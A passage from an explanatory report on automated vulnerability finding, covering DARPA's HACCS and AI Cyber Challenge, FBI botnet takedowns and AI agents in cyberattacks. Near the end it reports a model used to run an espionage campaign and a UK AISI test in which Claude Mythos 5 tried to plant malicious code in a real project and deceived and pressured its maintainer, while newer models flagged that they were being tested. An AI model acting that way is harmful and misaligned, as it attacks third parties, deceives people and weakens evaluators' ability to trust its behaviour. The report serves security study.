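RoboDuck ran fuzzers too, but Theori built it mainly around language models. The models and a conventional code analyzer first listed suspected flaws. RoboDuck then ranked these by the probability a model assigned to each being real. An agent with a debugger then tried to reach the suspicious code and trigger the flaw. If it failed, RoboDuck could still submit a patch after a delay, provided its earlier patches had done well enough.

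Theori spent $31,800 in the final, compared with Team Atlanta's $103,300, and earned about 6.6 points per thousand dollars to Team Atlanta's 3.8. It also scored more points than Team Atlanta for proving flaws in Java. But only 32% of its patches were correct, compared with 84% of Team Atlanta's. Most of the wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges. Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalty for wrong answers, and without penalties it would have finished second, ahead of Trail of Bits.

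Buttercup's designers divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools were inadequate. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they believed cheaper ones could handle small, well-defined tasks. Buttercup cost $39,600 to run in the final, and 79% of its patches were correct.

Both Theori and Trail of Bits had almost stopped scoring long before the end, so the ranking may not show which design was better, even though Team Atlanta's mixture beat Theori's heavier reliance on models.

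### What decided the scores

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether the systems kept running. The organizers released the challenges in seven batches. Buttercup's score leveled off after the third batch and RoboDuck's after the fourth. The likely cause was a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse, which came last, ran out of memory on its central scheduling computer and never recovered. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, proved 41 flaws but lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code.

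Atlantis had problems too. It failed without warning on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents. Team Atlanta recalls that only hours after submitting its final version, it found a one-line bug that could have ruined its chances.

To estimate how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on the same flaws in the laboratory. Ordinary parallel fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Given a crashing input for each flaw, a basic patching agent from Atlantis correctly repaired 31, and Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, repaired 33. The researchers conclude that a reliable system using only such tools could have finished in the top three.

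Together, the more elaborate systems found 22 planted flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, 15 of them in delta scans, where the supplied code change narrowed the search. Reaching some of these flaws required handling compressed data or complicated file formats, which a language model can learn about by reading the code. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with much of this advantage, which is plausible, but they did not test the systems without the models.

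Patching remained weak. Human reviewers found that 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the basic agent's, the two simpler systems, were wrong even though they had passed every automatic test. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Others stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of repetitions without fixing the cause. The more accurate contest systems did better, but 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of Buttercup's were still wrong. Busy maintainers are most likely to accept patches that pass their tests, so these errors matter more than the contest's mild penalty suggests.

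The study is not fully independent, because its authors include members of Team Atlanta and two other teams, along with staff of Kudu Dynamics, the HACCS contractor that organized the contest. Still, the finding that reliability mattered so much does little to promote the winners' technical ideas. The systems relied on models from 2025 or earlier, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make simpler systems possible.

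### What contest scores can measure

The organizers know which flaws they planted, so they can count the ones the systems missed. In 2025 the systems together proved all but nine of the 63 planted flaws. Nobody can count the real flaws they missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

The answer key also makes the test somewhat artificial. Three of the planted flaws were back doors labeled with the word "flag", and a system could repair them by deleting them. The supplied harnesses also made the task easier, since in ordinary software someone often has to write one first. The final included five challenges without harnesses, but DARPA did not score them.

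No opponent interfered with the systems in 2025, whereas the 2016 contestants tried to mislead each other. In most of its patched programs, one team added an obvious flaw that could not be reached on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Another team's exploits left an endless loop running on the victim's machine to slow its other services. Several teams hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied them. However, Price and colleagues found no system that exploited a flaw accidentally introduced by a rival's patch.

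The 2016 contest was also the only one of the two to score attacks, which ran on an operating system with seven system calls. In 2025, a crash was enough to demonstrate a flaw, so the later results are relevant to offense mainly for finding new flaws, a step that HACCS could largely skip.

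## Use outside contests: botnet removal, software repair and attack

Others had tried to clean up strangers' machines before HACCS. At the 2017 briefing, Keromytis told prospective contractors that acting on individual botnet devices was feasible in principle but "unreliable and unsafe", citing the worms Welchia, Santy and Hajime as examples. He also called such work risky and illegal for private companies, which had no reward for doing it.

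### Worms that fought other malware

Welchia spread in 2003 through the same kind of Windows flaw as another worm, Blaster. It deleted Blaster from each computer it reached and then tried to install Microsoft's patch, a step that HACCS would have left out. Microsoft found that the patch did not always install, and Welchia's search for more computers produced enough traffic to slow whole networks. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, a time limit of the sort DARPA later wanted, but this did not prevent the traffic.

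Santy is an odd example because it was destructive. In December 2004 it attacked 30,000 to 40,000 websites within a day through a flaw in the forum software phpBB and defaced their pages. Keromytis may have had in mind the anti-Santy worm that someone released soon afterwards to patch vulnerable forums. phpBB's developers had published a fix a month before Santy appeared, so the flaw was an n-day, like those HACCS agents were to use.

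Hajime is the closest of the three to HACCS, since it competed with Mirai for cameras and routers. Its author claimed to be securing these devices, and Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* confirms that it closed four ports through which other malware could enter. But it also installed its own back door, and the author could have turned the devices into an attack botnet at any time. Hajime accepted only messages signed with the author's cryptographic key, so nobody else could order it to stop. University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Hajime vs. Mirai, A Botnet Battle?* points out that Hajime's changes existed only in memory, so the protection vanished when the device restarted.

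### Removal with a warrant

The FBI has since removed malware from thousands of private devices with judges' permission. In December 2023 it disrupted KV Botnet, a network of hundreds of US home and small-office routers. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, used the network to hide the origin of its attacks. Most of the routers were Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

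The legal basis was Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets one magistrate judge authorize remote searches of computers that hackers have damaged in five or more federal districts. "Damage" includes any impairment of a computer's integrity, and the FBI argued that installing malware without permission qualifies. Deleting the malware counted as seizing it. In the warrant application, which the Justice Department published with redactions, an FBI agent argued that the owners' innocence did not matter, because courts have long allowed searches of innocent people's property for evidence of a crime.

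The FBI found the routers by using the botnet's own commands to send a request that only a router running the KV malware could receive and answer. Clean routers never reply, so this method largely avoids the false alarms that a HACCS traffic detector would raise. The FBI then deleted the malware and blocked its connections. The committee that proposed the rule had expected investigators to install software on victims' computers, but the FBI told the judge that it would not do so. A HACCS agent would have gone further than the FBI did, because the agent would have been installed software.

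The removal of PlugX, malware that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to steal files, was simpler still. A French law enforcement agency had gained access to the server that controlled one version of PlugX, and that version had a built-in command to delete itself. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* describes how the FBI tested the command and then, with the French agency, sent it to infected US computers when they contacted the server. The Justice Department says the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks under nine successive warrants.

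In April 2026 the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, which targeted hackers in Russian military intelligence. The hackers had changed the settings of TP-Link routers so that some requests for websites went to fraudulent copies, where the hackers could collect passwords. The routers were in more than 23 states, but MeriTalk noted that officials did not disclose the number of routers.

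| | KV Botnet | PlugX | Operation Masquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2023 | August 2024 to January 2025 | Announced April 2026 |
| FBI's action | Delete the malware and block its connections | Trigger the malware's self-delete command | Restore the settings and close the hackers' way in |
| Testing | On the relevant Cisco and NetGear routers | On the self-delete command | On TP-Link hardware and firmware, with MIT Lincoln Laboratory |
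| Notice to owners | Afterwards, mainly through internet providers | Afterwards, through internet providers | Afterwards, through internet providers |
| Remaining weakness | A restart removes the protection | The command does not patch the computer | A factory reset undoes the changes |

The Justice Department reports that none of these operations harmed the devices' normal functions, a claim that appears to rest mainly on tests done beforehand. Owners had no chance to refuse. For KV Botnet, the FBI asked to delay notice by up to 60 days because early publicity could have let the hackers destroy evidence or change their malware.

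The hackers noticed anyway, and between 8 and 11 December 2023 they targeted 3,045 devices, including about a third of the world's NetGear ProSAFE firewalls. *KV-botnet*, by Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, interprets this as an attempt to retake devices the FBI had cleaned and puts the reinfection rate at about 21%. Lumen also blocked traffic to the hackers' servers. By the end of January the researchers judged the main part of the botnet inactive, though it is hard to separate the FBI's contribution from Lumen's.

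A sister network called JDY, which the hackers used for scanning, recovered. The researchers suspect that the FBI had concentrated on the main network. JDY fell from about 1,500 devices to 650 by January 2024, but in June 2026 Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* reported more than 1,500 again. The network had once consisted entirely of two Cisco models but now included products from at least seven manufacturers.

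Two more operations in 2026 targeted quite different botnets. Sality had no central server to take over, because its infected computers communicated directly with one another. US and European authorities and the security company CrowdStrike exploited this design to cut more than 15,000 computers off from the botnet's operators, as Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. CrowdStrike had to analyze the malware extensively and called the operation its most complex botnet takeover.

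The other was Gootloader, which had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and gave ransomware gangs a way in. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced its removal from just over 100 servers. For infected systems in general, the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet providers and incident response teams to identify and notify victims. This notification process resembles the slow, case-by-case cleanup that DARPA had hoped to replace.

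### How far this is from HACCS

The FBI automated the repetitive part of these removals. The PlugX server could send the same command to thousands of computers, but people had chosen the command, tested it and described it to a judge before it went out. A HACCS agent would have had to navigate an unfamiliar network on its own and decide which action its rules of operation allowed. Testing one command on a few router models is much easier than testing an agent for every network it might enter.

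The FBI's method also has limits that HACCS might have overcome. It works best when investigators can send commands to the botnet. If a botnet accepts only signed messages, as Hajime did, investigators would need its author's key, a flaw in the malware or some other way into the devices. DARPA's interest in flaws in implants makes sense for such cases. The FBI also removed malware only from US devices, and from hundreds or thousands at a time, far fewer than Mirai had infected.

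The "operational partners" who were to receive HACCS could have included the military. In 2022, DARPA and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, started a joint program called Constellation to move research into operational use more quickly, and they signed an agreement in 2024. Constellation would be a natural way to transfer something like HACCS, but its existence doesn't show that any HACCS agent was transferred through it.

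### Repairing real software

The AI Cyber Challenge systems have been used more visibly outside their contest. After the August 2025 final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. Teams could earn this money in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 each, according to DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025). By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and DARPA had awarded $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 per flaw, and it left $570,000 of the prize money unclaimed.

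Maintainers' responses to the reports are available for two teams. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that the finalist team FuzzingBrain found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and had patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects, of which maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more. Together, the two teams' reports led to fixes for 45 of 87 flaws, or about half. Maintainers may have accepted fewer machine-written patches than that, because a maintainer can use the report but write a different fix.

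Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit that helped to report the real flaws found during the contest. Engineers at Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidates, but some were not worth reporting as security flaws. An exception could earn points in the contest, for instance, but the developers of Apache POI tell users to expect exceptions when the library processes documents and do not regard them as a security problem. Some projects had fixed flaws before anyone reported them, probably because the contest teams had already sent those projects fuzzing harnesses that found the same bugs. An existing fuzzing service had already found one of the flaws.

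This checking was meant to spare maintainers, whom Woeste describes as plagued by low-quality reports. She is speaking on their behalf, and her article does not measure how much work the contest's reports caused them. The systems found flaws without human help during the contest, but people were still needed to check the results afterward. Engineers put 27 of them through several rounds of testing before contacting anyone. Woeste suggests that future systems should first compare their findings with a project's documentation.

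The contest software was also hard for others to run. All seven systems depended on a cloud setup that the organizers shut down after the final, and Atlantis needs more than 20 cloud machines. *OSS-CRS* (2026) presents a common framework to replace the contest's infrastructure, with controls on how much each system spends on language models. After moving Atlantis to it, the researchers found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Trail of Bits instead released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop.

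Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the systems than open-source projects. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had vulnerability-hunting agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work in their environments, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. In the best-developed partnership, Trail of Bits and the US Department of Health and Human Services look for flaws in medical devices. The software in these devices usually comes as compiled code, so Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for it. Language models handle compiled code much worse than source code, which the 2025 contest supplied.

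### Agents that attack

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of the operation. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first documented autonomous cyberattack. The paper reports that Claude directed ordinary open-source tools for testing network security and broke into several networks at once. It calls the attack "fully automated" but also mentions limited human intervention, so "largely automated" is probably the safer description.

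The campaign required some of the abilities DARPA had wanted from HACCS agents, such as operating inside unfamiliar networks, but not HACCS's safeguards. Claude made mistakes in its reasoning and methods, but the attack still succeeded. A spy can try another target when an agent fails, and has little reason to care whether the agent disrupts a bystander's equipment.

Language models have also made progress on HACCS's exploit problem. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities after reading their public descriptions. That is almost exactly the task DARPA had set, although HACCS aimed for 1,000 exploits. The agent did poorly on flaws it had no description of.

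In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software first. Contest finalists were unimpressed. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now," and Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a large lab's model and get only uninformative bugs. Both men work for companies that have their own vulnerability-finding systems, so they are not neutral.

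Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), partly supports them. It found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding flaws. A maintainer can often repair a flaw after seeing a crash, whereas an attacker usually needs a working exploit. An improvement confined to exploits would therefore help attackers more, except where defenders use exploits to decide which repairs are urgent.

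Glasswing gave defenders a fairly short head start of two months. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, so the release did not give every user Mythos's full hacking ability. Defenders can find and repair many flaws in two months, but the repairs may not reach the machines that need them in that time.

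*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute that bears on a different HACCS problem, whether an agent stays within limits. Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and its cyber safeguards off, tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used deception to pressure the maintainer. No harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model did not attack less often if told that its target was a real, unrelated person, but when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

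The model's ability to recognize harm therefore did not reliably restrain it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. DARPA had planned to prove mathematically that HACCS agents obeyed their rules, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model's judgment. Engineers could still verify a conventional program that runs around the model and blocks it from contacting forbidden addresses.

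### Whether automation favors attackers or defenders

In DARPA's podcast, Michael Brown of Trail of Bits argues that defenders should gain most from tools that work cheaply at large scale, because they have to protect everything all the time while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute see an advantage for attackers. One person can deploy an attacking agent with little infrastructure, but an organization that wants automated defense must fit it into existing systems, check its work and coordinate the people affected.

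Much depends on how quickly patches reach machines. At the contest's award ceremony, US health official Jim O'Neill said that patching a vulnerability takes an average of 491 days in health care and 60 to 90 days in most other industries, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. In a simple model where each unpatched machine has the same chance of receiving the patch every day and the average delay is *T* days, the share still unpatched after *t* days is e^(−*t*/*T*).

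| Time since the patch came out | Unpatched, average delay of 75 days | Unpatched, average delay of 491 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% | 99.8% |
| 30 days | 67% | 94% |
| 1 year | 0.8% | 48% |

A published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw. If automation cut the time they need to write an exploit from 30 days to one, the share of machines open to attack when the exploit is ready would rise from 67% to 99% in most industries. In health care it would rise only from 94% to 99.8%, because nearly all the machines are still exposed after a month. These percentages depend on how long owners take to install the patch, so writing it faster would not change them.

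JDY's behavior fits the pessimistic view. Black Lotus Labs saw it scan more for equipment made by Fortinet, a security company, immediately after a new flaw was disclosed, presumably to find targets before their owners installed the patch. But this is not evidence that AI has shifted the balance, because JDY is a conventional scanner that works from a list of matching rules, and attackers were exploiting slow patching long before language models could write code.

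Defenders benefit most when flaws are found before the software ships, since nobody then has to install a patch. CyberScoop reports that Carney hopes developers will use the contest systems to do this. So far, the published results mostly concern flaws in software already in use. Fixing a widely used open-source component can still protect many products, but only after each manufacturer adopts the new version and gets it to customers.

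Automation therefore seems most likely to favor defenders where developers check code before release and updates install automatically. Attackers have the advantage on old devices that nobody maintains, which were largely the focus of HACCS. Most of the routers in the KV Botnet could not have received even a perfect automatic patch through normal updates, because their manufacturers had stopped issuing them. The FBI advised owners to replace the routers.
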